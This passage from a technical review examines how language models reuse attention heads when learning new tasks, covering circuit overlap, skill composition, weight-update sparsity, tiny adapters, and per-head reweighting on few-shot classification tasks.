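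They traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced output reaches only one chosen later component. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has appeared before, and "mover" heads at the end copy one of the candidate answers. The circuits differ in the middle. For indirect objects, three inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. For colours, three other heads send the mover heads information about which object the question concerns.

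GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three possible colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active here too, but helped very little because they spread their attention over all the colours. They forced these three heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for indirect objects.

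The experimenters had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the 93.7% doesn't measure what the model can do on its own. It does show that the link from inhibition heads to mover heads works on a task where the model wasn't using it well. Fine-tuning could exploit this kind of existing link by giving the inhibition heads a better signal. The two tasks share a procedure for choosing among candidates in the prompt, but neither contains the other, so this isn't yet a case of composition.

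Not all tasks share parts in this way. Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit for the year-completion task in GPT-2 small has essentially no overlap with the one for indirect objects. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that parts either will or won't be reused in a new setting. It also notes, from its own experiments, that two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no" may share heads because they weigh evidence in the same way, or only because they give the answer in the same form. The arithmetic circuits have the same problem, since they all end in a number.

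### Combining circuits for string edits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, ran unions of circuits in isolation. They trained a small transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, such as by copying a string, reversing it, writing it twice ("repeat") or writing it once and then repeating the last symbol ("echo"). They found a circuit for each of ten operations by learning which individual activations the model could do without, and replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average.

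The union of two circuits can do a task that neither circuit can do alone. The circuits for repeat and reverse both fail at echo, but their union got 78% of echo problems right. The union of the circuits for reversing and for swapping the first and last symbols got 33% right at shift, which moves the first symbol to the end.

A union of circuits can also lose abilities. The reverse circuit alone solved 96% of the reversal problems and the swap circuit 27%, while their union solved 45%. If circuits were self-contained modules, adding one to another should leave the old ability intact. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the union moves the model's internal activity towards a state that happens to work for some other operation. This fits the results better than the idea that the union combines the two circuits' abilities, since echo is not naturally described as a mixture of repeating and reversing.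 Size may also play a role, because the whole model performs all of these operations well and every addition to a circuit brings it closer to the whole model. Adding an equal number of random activations to the repeat circuit would show how much of the 78% comes from size.

The most suggestive evidence about composition comes from the copy circuit, which is the smallest of the ten and lies largely inside the others. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap can all copy, but the copy circuit can't do repeat, even though repeating a string only means copying it twice. So the repeat circuit includes the copy circuit plus something more, perhaps whatever keeps track of when to start again.

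Scoring a circuit on all the output symbols can be misleading. In this study, the copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the full model on swap, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping require different answers. The higher score came from the middle of the string, which both operations leave unchanged. Overlap between circuits was also a poor guide to function. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift shared more activations than most, with Jaccard indices of 0.36–0.42, yet they did worse than other circuits on one another's tasks. For most pairs the index was 0.20–0.30, which may be barely above chance, because two random selections the size of the largest circuit (39% of the activations) would score 0.24.

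A union of heads also doesn't record the order of steps, which matters in many complex tasks. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studied 15 two-step tasks and found that models carry out the steps in sequence across their layers. Decoding the residual stream layer by layer showed the intermediate result before the final one. For such a task, the heads for the second step must be in later layers than those for the first, or they will run before their input is ready. A sum of head scores or a list of shared heads would not reveal this problem.

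### Training on the parts

Only behavioural tests can show whether a model can do a complex task after training on its parts. The right benchmark is the accuracy expected if the model made no additional mistakes in joining the steps. If it gets each of two steps right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it should get 64% of the combined problems right, and only a result well below that is a failure of composition.

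In most recent experiments, training a model on separate skills has not been enough for it to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen-2.5-1.5B to answer questions both by recalling facts learned in training and by reading new facts in the prompt. The model learned both skills but did poorly on questions that needed a remembered fact and a new one together. Training directly on these combined questions gave about 90% on test questions of the same kind, but it took 180,000 examples, compared with 88,000 for recall and 3,000 for reading. That is about twice as many as both skills needed together, whereas one would expect the combined task to need fewer examples than its parts if it only required activating both sets of heads.

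Reinforcement learning on separate skills has the same weakness. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on the skills in each of its pairs of mathematical skills, leaving out every problem that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, which would predict at least 48% on the combined problems. In almost all cases, however, the models failed to combine the two skills. The exceptions were pairs of conceptually close skills.

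*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on single skills with training them on chains of different skills. Training on chains clearly improved performance on chains, while training on single skills brought little or no gain over the starting model, however many switches between skills a problem required. In a chain, the output of one skill has to become a suitable input for the next, and training on single skills gives the model no practice at this step.

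Once models have had some practice at chaining, they can extend it. *Composition-RL* (2026) built training problems in which the answer to one question is needed to solve another, then tested models on chains of three. Average accuracy over eight attempts was much higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
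| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The smallest model's gain could come entirely from getting better at the individual problems, rather than from better chaining. A model that solves each problem 74% of the time would solve 40% of the chains of three, and one that solves each problem 89% of the time would solve about 70%. Measuring accuracy on the separate parts of the same chains would distinguish the two explanations.

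A problem's difficulty depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, where the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They described each solution as a tree, so that $(a+b)\times(c+d)$ is balanced and $a-(b\times(c+d))$ leans to the right. Models trained only with reinforcement learning solved problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and with new tree shapes, which suggests that they were reusing smaller calculations. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with trees that lean to the right. These may be harder because the model has to write down the first number before it has worked out the rest.

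### Whether reinforcement learning is needed

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills where supervised fine-tuning can't. In an experiment described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues first trained models on single functions such as $f$ and $g$, but not on the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination and use it in new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* reports a similar result, but its models generalised to the combined questions only if they had already learned both separate skills.

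*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result and notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite number system. All the models first learned the single calculations through supervised fine-tuning, and some were also trained on chains of two. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations then helped only the models already trained on chains of two. The others did not improve at all, although they had learned every calculation the chains required.

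A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces occasionally. If a model solves a chain once in 1,000 attempts and writes eight answers to each problem, more than 99% of the problems will give it no correct answer to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' models had to find a combination of two functions, whereas those in *Select and Improve* had to start with at least three parts. Starting the reinforcement learning itself with chains of two would test this explanation.

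Differences in training data can also be mistaken for differences between training methods. A model fine-tuned on separate skills has seen no combined problems, while one that is then trained on combined problems with reinforcement learning has seen many, along with its own attempts at them. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* examined generalisation more broadly and found that much of the difference between the methods disappears when the data are comparable. Supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same total budget of sampled answers, and better when the training answers also came from a well-chosen mixture of sources. This result may not extend to chaining skills, but it means that a fair test has to give both methods the same number and variety of combined problems.

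The practice at chaining matters more for the reuse explanation than the choice of method, because these models had the separate skills and still had to learn how to connect them. If attention heads do the connecting, they should appear in the complex task's pattern but in neither basic pattern. A regression could miss these heads even with an $R^2$ of 0.97. Running the regression on a model before and after it learns to chain would be a good way to look for them.

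### Adding weight changes

Task arithmetic tries to combine skills without further training, by adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. If training on maths changes the base weights $\Phi_0$ by $\Delta\Phi_1$ and training on code changes them by $\Delta\Phi_2$, the merged model has the weights

$$\Phi = \Phi_0 + \lambda_1\,\Delta\Phi_1 + \lambda_2\,\Delta\Phi_2$$

where the experimenter chooses the factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. This resembles the regression on head scores, but adding weights doesn't add scores. What a head carries depends on the product $W_V W_O$. If maths training changes these matrices by $V_1$ and $O_1$, and code training changes them by $V_2$ and $O_2$, the product in the merged model (with both factors at one) includes the terms $V_1O_2$ and $V_2O_1$, which neither trained model contained. They are small when the changes are small, though later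 layers can amplify them.

The part of the change that all tasks share also complicates merging. Let the changes for maths and code be $c+m$ and $c+k$, where $c$ is the shared part. Adding them gives $2c+m+k$, which includes $c$ twice. Averaging them includes $c$ only once but halves $m$ and $k$. Separating out $c$ and adding it once to $m+k$ would avoid both problems.

A merged model can also count as a success merely by doing maths problems and coding problems about as well as the two separate models did. Testing for composition requires giving it problems that need both skills, such as those in SGSM, and comparing its accuracy on them with the accuracy expected from its separate skills.

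## Measuring how small the change is and how few examples it needs

The third claim is that training on a small number of examples can greatly alter a model's head scores by changing "a few parameters". A change can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, adding 0.001 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of the entries, but the change has rank 1,000, the highest possible. Adding 0.001 to every entry changes all one million of them, but the change has rank one, and training could produce it by adjusting a single number.

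Zhao and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and compared the head scores at each one with the base model's scores on the same task, using the correlation and mean squared difference between the two sets of scores. In all three models, the pattern of scores changed fastest in the first steps. The pattern in OPT-6.7B, the weakest model, changed more than in the other two on most tasks, especially MATH, and seemed to need more examples to settle. They conclude that a model learns quickly when pretraining has already given it enough relevant knowledge.

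Their experiment was small in some senses but not in others:

| Quantity | In this experiment |
|---|---|
| Weights allowed to move | All |
| Weights that moved | No count given |
| Size of the movement | Probably small, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ |
| Dimensions searched | No restriction |
| Training steps | Few for most of the shift |
| Training examples | Few for most of the shift |

In the first pass over the data, each step uses new examples (at least 16 with their settings), so an early checkpoint has taken few steps and seen little data. The experiment is therefore evidence that a few steps on a few examples can shift the pattern, but not that changing a few parameters can.

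The comparison between models is weaker because the three models differ in much more than their knowledge, and because the mean squared difference depends on the scale of the scores. If one model's scores were all twice as large as another's, the same proportional change would give a mean squared difference four times as large.

### Searching a few hundred dimensions

The best-known direct test of how many numbers fine-tuning needs is older than most current language models. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced the usual search over all the weights with a search over $d$ numbers:

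$$\theta = \theta_0 + P u$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights, $u$ is a list of $d$ numbers, all initially zero, and $P$ is a random projection that turns $u$ into a change to every weight. Training adjusts only $u$. Aghajanyan and colleagues repeated this for many values of $d$. They took the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning as their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, for instance, the target is 76.5%.

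They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, on two tasks. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same thing and has about 3,700 training examples. QQP asks the same about pairs of questions and has about 363,000. The table shows the results for the version of the method that also trains one scaling factor per layer, which counts towards $d$:

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
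| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, yet 207 random directions are enough to reach the target on MRPC. Geometry helps explain why. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always hits a given plane but misses a given line. In general, a random search space usually meets the set of good solutions if their dimensions add up to at least the number of weights. The result therefore suggests that reaching the target puts only a few hundred conditions on the weights, leaving them free to vary in all other directions.

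Pretraining seems to make the intrinsic dimension this low. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily as pretraining went on, even though pretraining didn't include those tasks. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. Both findings fit the reuse explanation, since a model that already has most of what a task needs should require fewer adjustments.

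The 90% target is fairly lenient. On a task with two equally common answers, if full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, the target is only 81%, and guessing already gives 50%. The experiment also doesn't show which parts of the model the task uses, because each of the 207 numbers shifts weights throughout the network. The change is small in dimension but involves almost every weight. The experiment doesn't show that few examples are enough either, because the training sets had thousands of examples or more.

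### Keeping one weight in ten thousand

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, instead asked how many of the changed weights matter. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base in the usual way, then moved a small selection of the new values into the pretrained model, a procedure they call grafting:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

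The mask $\gamma$ is one for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and zero for each weight that keeps its pretrained value. The search for the mask starts with the weights that changed most during fine-tuning, then uses gradient descent to adjust the selection and lower the loss on the task.

In the experiments with the most data, at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) were enough to preserve at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on every task. Results were nearly as good in the 64-shot experiments (64 examples, in this literature usually per class). Average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.7% on single-sentence tasks and from 73.3% to 70.6% on two-sentence tasks, though three of the 13 tasks kept less than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

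Choosing the same number of weights by how far they had moved worked much worse. This agrees with the earlier findings that the layers and heads that changed most were often not the ones that mattered most. When Panigrahi and colleagues went back to the pretrained model and trained only the weights their own method had chosen, accuracy on QNLI, a question-answering task, was 87.4%, compared with 88.0% for full fine-tuning.

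Counting only the 8,500 weights understates the size of the graft, because the choice of weights also carries information. Recording which 8,500 of the 85 million weights were chosen takes about 125,000 bits, before storing any of their values. The search chose them using the task's data, so part of the skill may lie in the selection.

The result also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Models fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, had no small graft that worked well unless training included a penalty on the total movement of the weights. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so weights with tiny gradients can move about as far as those with large ones. This probably spreads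 the learning over more weights.

Grafts can also be task-specific. Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight datasets together and found a separate graft for each dataset. The grafts hardly overlapped, and each mainly improved performance on its own task and a few similar ones. But the grafts consist of individual weights scattered through the model, so they don't show that the tasks rely on separate attention heads.

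### Sparse updates and rounding

Even full fine-tuning can leave most weights unchanged when it uses reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5–96.0% of the weights did not change. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

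The changed weights were few but spread over nearly all the matrices. As in the diagonal example, the changes covered almost every dimension, with more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This high rank is expected, because changing even a random 5% of the entries in a large matrix almost certainly gives a full-rank change.

Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, this model scored 72.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained model. After training, 90.5% of its weights were within 0.00001 of their values in the fully trained model. So the weights left out of the second run didn't need to change, but the team had to complete a full training run to identify them.

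The training data seems to matter more than whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. A model that already gives the training answers a high probability needs less change to fit them.

Part of the sparsity comes from the way computers store the weights. Most training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. A change to a weight $w$ shows up only if it is larger than roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold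 is about 0.00004, but Adam at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ moves the weight by about 0.000001, which is about 40 times too small to show up.

Many systems keep a more precise copy of the weights so that small steps can add up until they cross the rounding threshold. If a system writes each step straight into bfloat16, ordinary rounding discards the small ones. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this rounding affects the best learning rate. When weights were instead rounded up or down at random, so that small steps survived on average, the best learning rate fell to the level found with 32-bit weights.

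A direct test suggests that the sparsity is not needed for learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, and the models performed identically without any sparsity. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the changed weights again with a method suited to bfloat16. Reinforcement learning had left 36–92% of the weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning 0.6–18.8%, so the difference between the two methods is real. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

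Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning tends to change the same weights each time. They compared five models trained from one starting point with different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one layer, the sets of changed weights had an average overlap of 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. But rounding alone would also produce some overlap, because small weights need smaller updates to change after rounding, and all the runs start with the same small weights. A better baseline would be the overlap between random sets of weights with similar magnitudes.

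Rounding also matters for the early checkpoints of Zhao and colleagues, who trained in bfloat16 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Suppose they used Adam with a higher-precision copy of the weights, and that the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. Even if every step pushed each weight in the same direction, ten steps would change only about 10% of the bfloat16 values, while 100 steps would change about 80%. Rounding to bfloat16 might therefore make the phrase "a few parameters" accurate for the very first steps.

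A small movement of the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour either. *RL's Razor* compared measures for predicting how much a small image-recognition network forgets when it learns a new task. The KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34–58%.

### Adapters with very few numbers

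The numbers behind the intrinsic dimension results come from 2020 and from models that classify sentences. More recent adapters, the small sets of parameters that methods such as LoRA add, have become smaller still. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-two LoRA trains 16,384 numbers. LoRA-XS, a later method, trains only four, because it takes the outer matrices from the pretrained weights and freezes them:

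$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^T$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$, which finds the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. LoRA-XS trains only the small square matrix $R$. With 200 matrices of this size, LoRA would train about 3.3 million numbers and LoRA-XS would train 800.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) extends this design to TinyLoRA, an adapter for reinforcement learning that can shrink to a single trained number. An adapter with fewer trained numbers than the model has matrices must leave some matrices unchanged or share a number among several. The paper starts from the premise that reinforcement learning needs little capacity, so its very small adapters don't imply that supervised fine-tuning could work with as few trained numbers.

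Counting only the trained parameters leaves out what the frozen part contributes. In LoRA-XS, the frozen matrices $U$ and $V$ already contain the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix, and training can only recombine them. If such an adapter succeeds, that is good evidence that the model already had useful directions, and better evidence than the success of an equally small change that could use any direction. But it doesn't show that full training would use the same directions. Zhu and colleagues found that full reinforcement learning mostly avoided them, and that PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from them, gave no obvious gain.

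### Why a few examples can be enough

A large model can fit a small training set in countless ways, most of which would fail on new examples. Restricting the search reduces this risk. Aghajanyan and colleagues derive a bound for a model trained through $d$ numbers on $m$ examples:

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right)$$

With 207 numbers and the 3,700 examples of MRPC, the square root is 0.24. With all 355 million weights it would be about 310, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed one. With 207 numbers and 100 examples it is 1.44, also above one, so this bound doesn't explain few-shot fine-tuning. The bound also applies only to models trained within the small search space, and the $O$ notation omits an unknown constant.

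A related bound has explicit constants. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, describe a result by Zakerinia and colleagues for models trained on several tasks. For a single task, it limits the gap between test and training error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to describe the learned model and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. If the pretrained weights are fixed in advance, only the change to them needs describing. Storing 207 numbers at 16 bits each takes 3,312 bits. With 3,700 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the gap could still be as large as 56 percentage points. If learning the task meant choosing one of 1,000 existing features, which takes 10 bits, then 100 examples would limit the gap to 22 points.

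Choosing among existing features can take even fewer examples when one of them fits perfectly. Suppose a model contains 1,000 features, one of which separates positive from negative reviews, while each of the others matches the correct label at random half the time. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong features. About one wrong feature is left after 10 examples, and the chance that any remain after 20 is about 0.1%. A model without a suitable feature would first have to build one, and 20 labels contain very little information for that.

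These figures are only an illustration, because real fine-tuning has to combine many imperfect features. But the same reasoning probably applies to the 200 generic dialogues that made a base model follow misleading hints. The base model already had heads that passed on a hint's influence, so fine-tuning on the dialogues didn't have to change much.

Grafting gives some experimental evidence that a smaller change limits overfitting. Fine-tuned models tend to be too confident in their wrong answers. On the two-sentence tasks with the most data, grafting reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Training only the selected weights from the start kept most of this benefit on the four tasks that Panigrahi and colleagues report. BitFit, which trains a different small set of weights, kept much less of it, so the number of trained weights isn't the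 only factor.

### Fine-tuning as a linear model

If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, one can replace the model with a straight-line approximation around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one output for input $x$, such as the logit of "positive" minus that of "negative". For a small change $\Delta$,

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \phi(x)^T\Delta, \qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

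The vector $\phi(x)$ lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. It depends on the input and the pretrained weights, but not on the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore amounts to linear regression on features that pretraining has fixed.

Now take one step of gradient descent on a training example $x'$. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the weights change by $-\eta g\,\phi(x')$. The output on another input $x$ then changes by

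$$-\eta g\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x')=\phi(x)^T\phi(x')$$

The function $K$, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are for the model. Suppose the training example is the positive review "A joy to watch", with $g=-0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$. If its kernel value is 4 with "A delightful film" and 0.2 with a sentence about train times, the step raises the model's output by 0.2 for the review and by only 0.01 for the sentence about trains. A few examples are enough when pretraining has produced high kernel values between inputs that need the same answer.

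In the kernel view, the number of examples also limits the size of the search space. Gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of multiples of the vectors $\phi(x')$, one for each training example. With 100 examples and a single output, the total change therefore lies in a space of at most 100 dimensions, however many weights the model has. These dimensions depend on the training data, unlike the random ones in the experiments on intrinsic dimension.

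For attention heads, this is a strict form of the reuse explanation. Slightly strengthening a head changes the output at a rate already set by the pretrained model. Fine-tuning combines such effects without giving any head a new function. Methods that train one number per head rely on a very small set of these effects.

Head scores can still change under this view, because each example's contribution to the loss changes. Suppose one head helps only with easy problems and another only with hard ones, and both start with a score of −0.05. If training reduces the gradient on the easy problems to a tenth of its original size and on the hard ones to a half, the scores become −0.005 and −0.025. The pattern of scores changes even though both heads work as before. This could partly explain the fast early shift that Zhao and colleagues found.

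The approximation fails when the weights move far enough to change the features. This is likely to happen in softmax attention, because a head that redirects its attention can change the output much more than its initial slope predicts. The small counting models described earlier were more likely to develop a new mechanism at higher learning rates, as expected if larger weight movements leave the linear range. Researchers can test the approximation on a real task by training the linear version on the same examples and comparing its answers with the fine-tuned model's.

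### A threshold for specialised heads

If the necessary heads don't exist yet, the amount of data can have a more abrupt effect. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small 32-head BERT models from random weights on datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 text sequences. They measured specialisation by how often the best head linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically, such as an article to its noun.

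With little data, the models overfitted before such heads appeared. Once the dataset passed a certain size, the accuracy of the best head rose sharply and the error on new text changed abruptly. Heads for the four most common grammatical relations emerged at about the same dataset size. Catteau and colleagues trained each model separately on a fixed dataset, so they could distinguish the effect of more data from the effect of more training steps, which increase together when a model sees each example only once.

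They explain the jump with a simplified model they can solve mathematically. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which contains a hidden signal, and two attention heads have to find it. Part of the signal always points the same way, while another part flips sign at random between sequences. One attention pattern is enough to find the constant part, but using the flipping part takes two heads, one for each sign.

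Below a critical ratio of examples to dimensions, both heads learn the constant part and ignore the other. Above it they separate, and the error starts to fall faster. In a version with several signals of different strengths, the heads pick them up one after another, starting with the strongest, so weaker signals need more data. The training also penalises large weights, and the strength of this penalty affects where the threshold lies. In the limit of a very strong penalty, specialisation begins when

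$$\frac{N}{D} > \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $D$ the number of dimensions, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, and $C$ the rate at which specialising begins to lower the error. Doubling such a strong penalty doubles the data required. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* had studied the same kind of model with a steady supply of new data and found that heads specialise in stages as training goes on. Catteau and colleagues show that, in this limit, the same quantity $C$ determines both how much data and how much training time specialisation takes.

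When the penalty is weak, the model still has a threshold, but there can be a range of dataset sizes below it in which the two heads differ only because they have fitted different noise. They don't use the flipping signal. A difference between heads is therefore evidence of specialisation only if it improves performance on new data.

The threshold does not carry over directly to fine-tuning. A randomly initialised model has no specialised heads, and they develop only if the data favours separate roles strongly enough. A pretrained model already has heads with distinct roles, so fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken them gradually. A threshold seems more likely when a task needs something the base model lacks, such as a connection that carries the result of one step to the next. To look for one, researchers could fine-tune separate models on 50, 100, 200 and more examples until each model's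 validation loss stops improving, then check whether accuracy and the effect of removing particular heads rise smoothly or jump together.

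## Adapting a model by training a few numbers per head

If a pretrained model already has the heads a task needs, it should be able to learn the task by changing only how strongly each head acts. Testing this helps evaluate the reuse explanation, because strengthening or weakening a head can't give it a new function. Training so few numbers may also help when labelled examples are scarce, since it leaves less room for overfitting.

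### One factor per head

Oikarinen and colleagues call their version Attention Head Reweighting (AHR). It works as follows:

1. Give each head a number $\beta_h$, initially zero, and multiply the head's output by $1+\beta_h$. The attention step of a layer becomes
$$z' = z + \sum_h (1+\beta_h)\,h(z)$$
2. Build training prompts from a short instruction and ten labelled examples in random order.
3. Freeze the model and train only the $\beta_h$, making the following sum as small as possible:
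$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid X_i) + \lambda\Big(\sum_h |\beta_h|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$
4. Multiply each head's matrix $W_O$ by its factor, so that the adapted model needs no extra computation.

Here $X_i$ is the $i$-th input together with all the labelled examples before it in the prompt. The last term penalises large changes, with $p$ equal to 1 or 2. A $\beta_h$ of 0.5 makes a head 50% stronger, and −1 removes it. At the start of training, the slope of the prediction loss with respect to $\beta_h$ is the signed head score described earlier, so training begins by strengthening the heads whose scores indicate that this would lower the loss.

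Oikarinen and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of steps and $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training examples. With ten examples, this means training on eight and checking on the other two, five times, holding out a different two each time. The options for the number of steps included zero, which leaves the model unchanged.

The experiments covered GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on six classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, news topics, emotions in tweets, phishing links, toxic comments, and "jailbreak" prompts that try to make a model break its rules. AHR trained between 512 and 1,200 numbers, depending on the model, while rank-one LoRA trained between 106,496 and 479,232. The table gives accuracy averaged over models, tasks and ten random draws of training examples. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that shifts rank between matrices during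 training, and (IA)³ is another scaling method, described below.

| Training examples | LoRA | AdaLoRA | (IA)³ | AHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.27% | 71.22% | 67.88% | 74.95% |
| 30 | 77.32% | 77.47% | 77.83% | 79.83% |
| 50 | 80.70% | 80.03% | 79.81% | 81.34% |
| 100 | 83.05% | 82.70% | 81.27% | 82.68% |

AHR's lead is largest at ten examples and gone by 100. From about 300 examples, the other methods do better, which would make sense if overfitting is no longer the main problem and AHR is held back by the limited changes it can make to the model. Even at ten examples, the lead depends on the task. AHR beat the best other method by 6 to 8 percentage points on phishing, jailbreaks and toxic comments and by 2 points on sentiment, but at least one other method beat it on news topics and emotions.

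Much of AHR's lead at ten examples comes from training runs in which the other methods failed badly. With Qwen3-8B on toxic comments, LoRA averaged 38%, worse than guessing between the two labels, while AHR reached 83%. The same model also reached 83% without any training when it had the ten examples in its prompt, so AHR succeeded on this task mostly by not making the model worse.

### Plain in-context learning as the baseline

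Averaging the six tasks separately for each model shows how strong this baseline is at ten examples:

| Model | In-context learning, no training | LoRA | AHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54.5% | 55.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.3% | 68.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 70.2% | 81.8% |

AHR beat plain in-context learning on five of six tasks for each of the two weaker models, and lost on five of six for each of the two stronger ones. Four models is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. Adjusting the heads can help a weak model because it uses the examples in its prompt poorly, while a strong model already gets about as much out of ten examples as it can. If the pattern holds, training any parameters on ten examples should be even less worthwhile for today's larger models.

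With more examples, AHR can overtake prompting. When classifying tweets into six emotions, going from 10 to 100 examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 54.6% to 56.9%, while AHR's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 61.4%. Training seems worth trying once adding examples to the prompt stops helping.

How the prompts were built mattered more than which parameters were trained. On sentiment and phishing, training on prompts with ten examples raised scores by about 10 points over training on one example at a time, both for AHR and the other methods. Without the ten-example prompts, none of the trained models beat in-context learning.

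### Which heads the training changed

To see which heads mattered, Oikarinen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with $p=1$, which pushes most of the $\beta_h$ to zero. On phishing links with 100 examples, changing one head improved accuracy by about 2 points, and changing five by about 4.

They then compared the changes across four of the tasks. Two heads near the end of the network received large positive values on every task, while most of the others changed on only one. Doubling the output of these two heads, with no other change to the model, raised average accuracy over the four tasks from 70.68% to 71.67%. Disabling them lowered it to 66.81%. The model uses these heads, but doubling their output helps only a little. The experiment has no comparison with random pairs of heads, so it's unclear how unusual either effect is.

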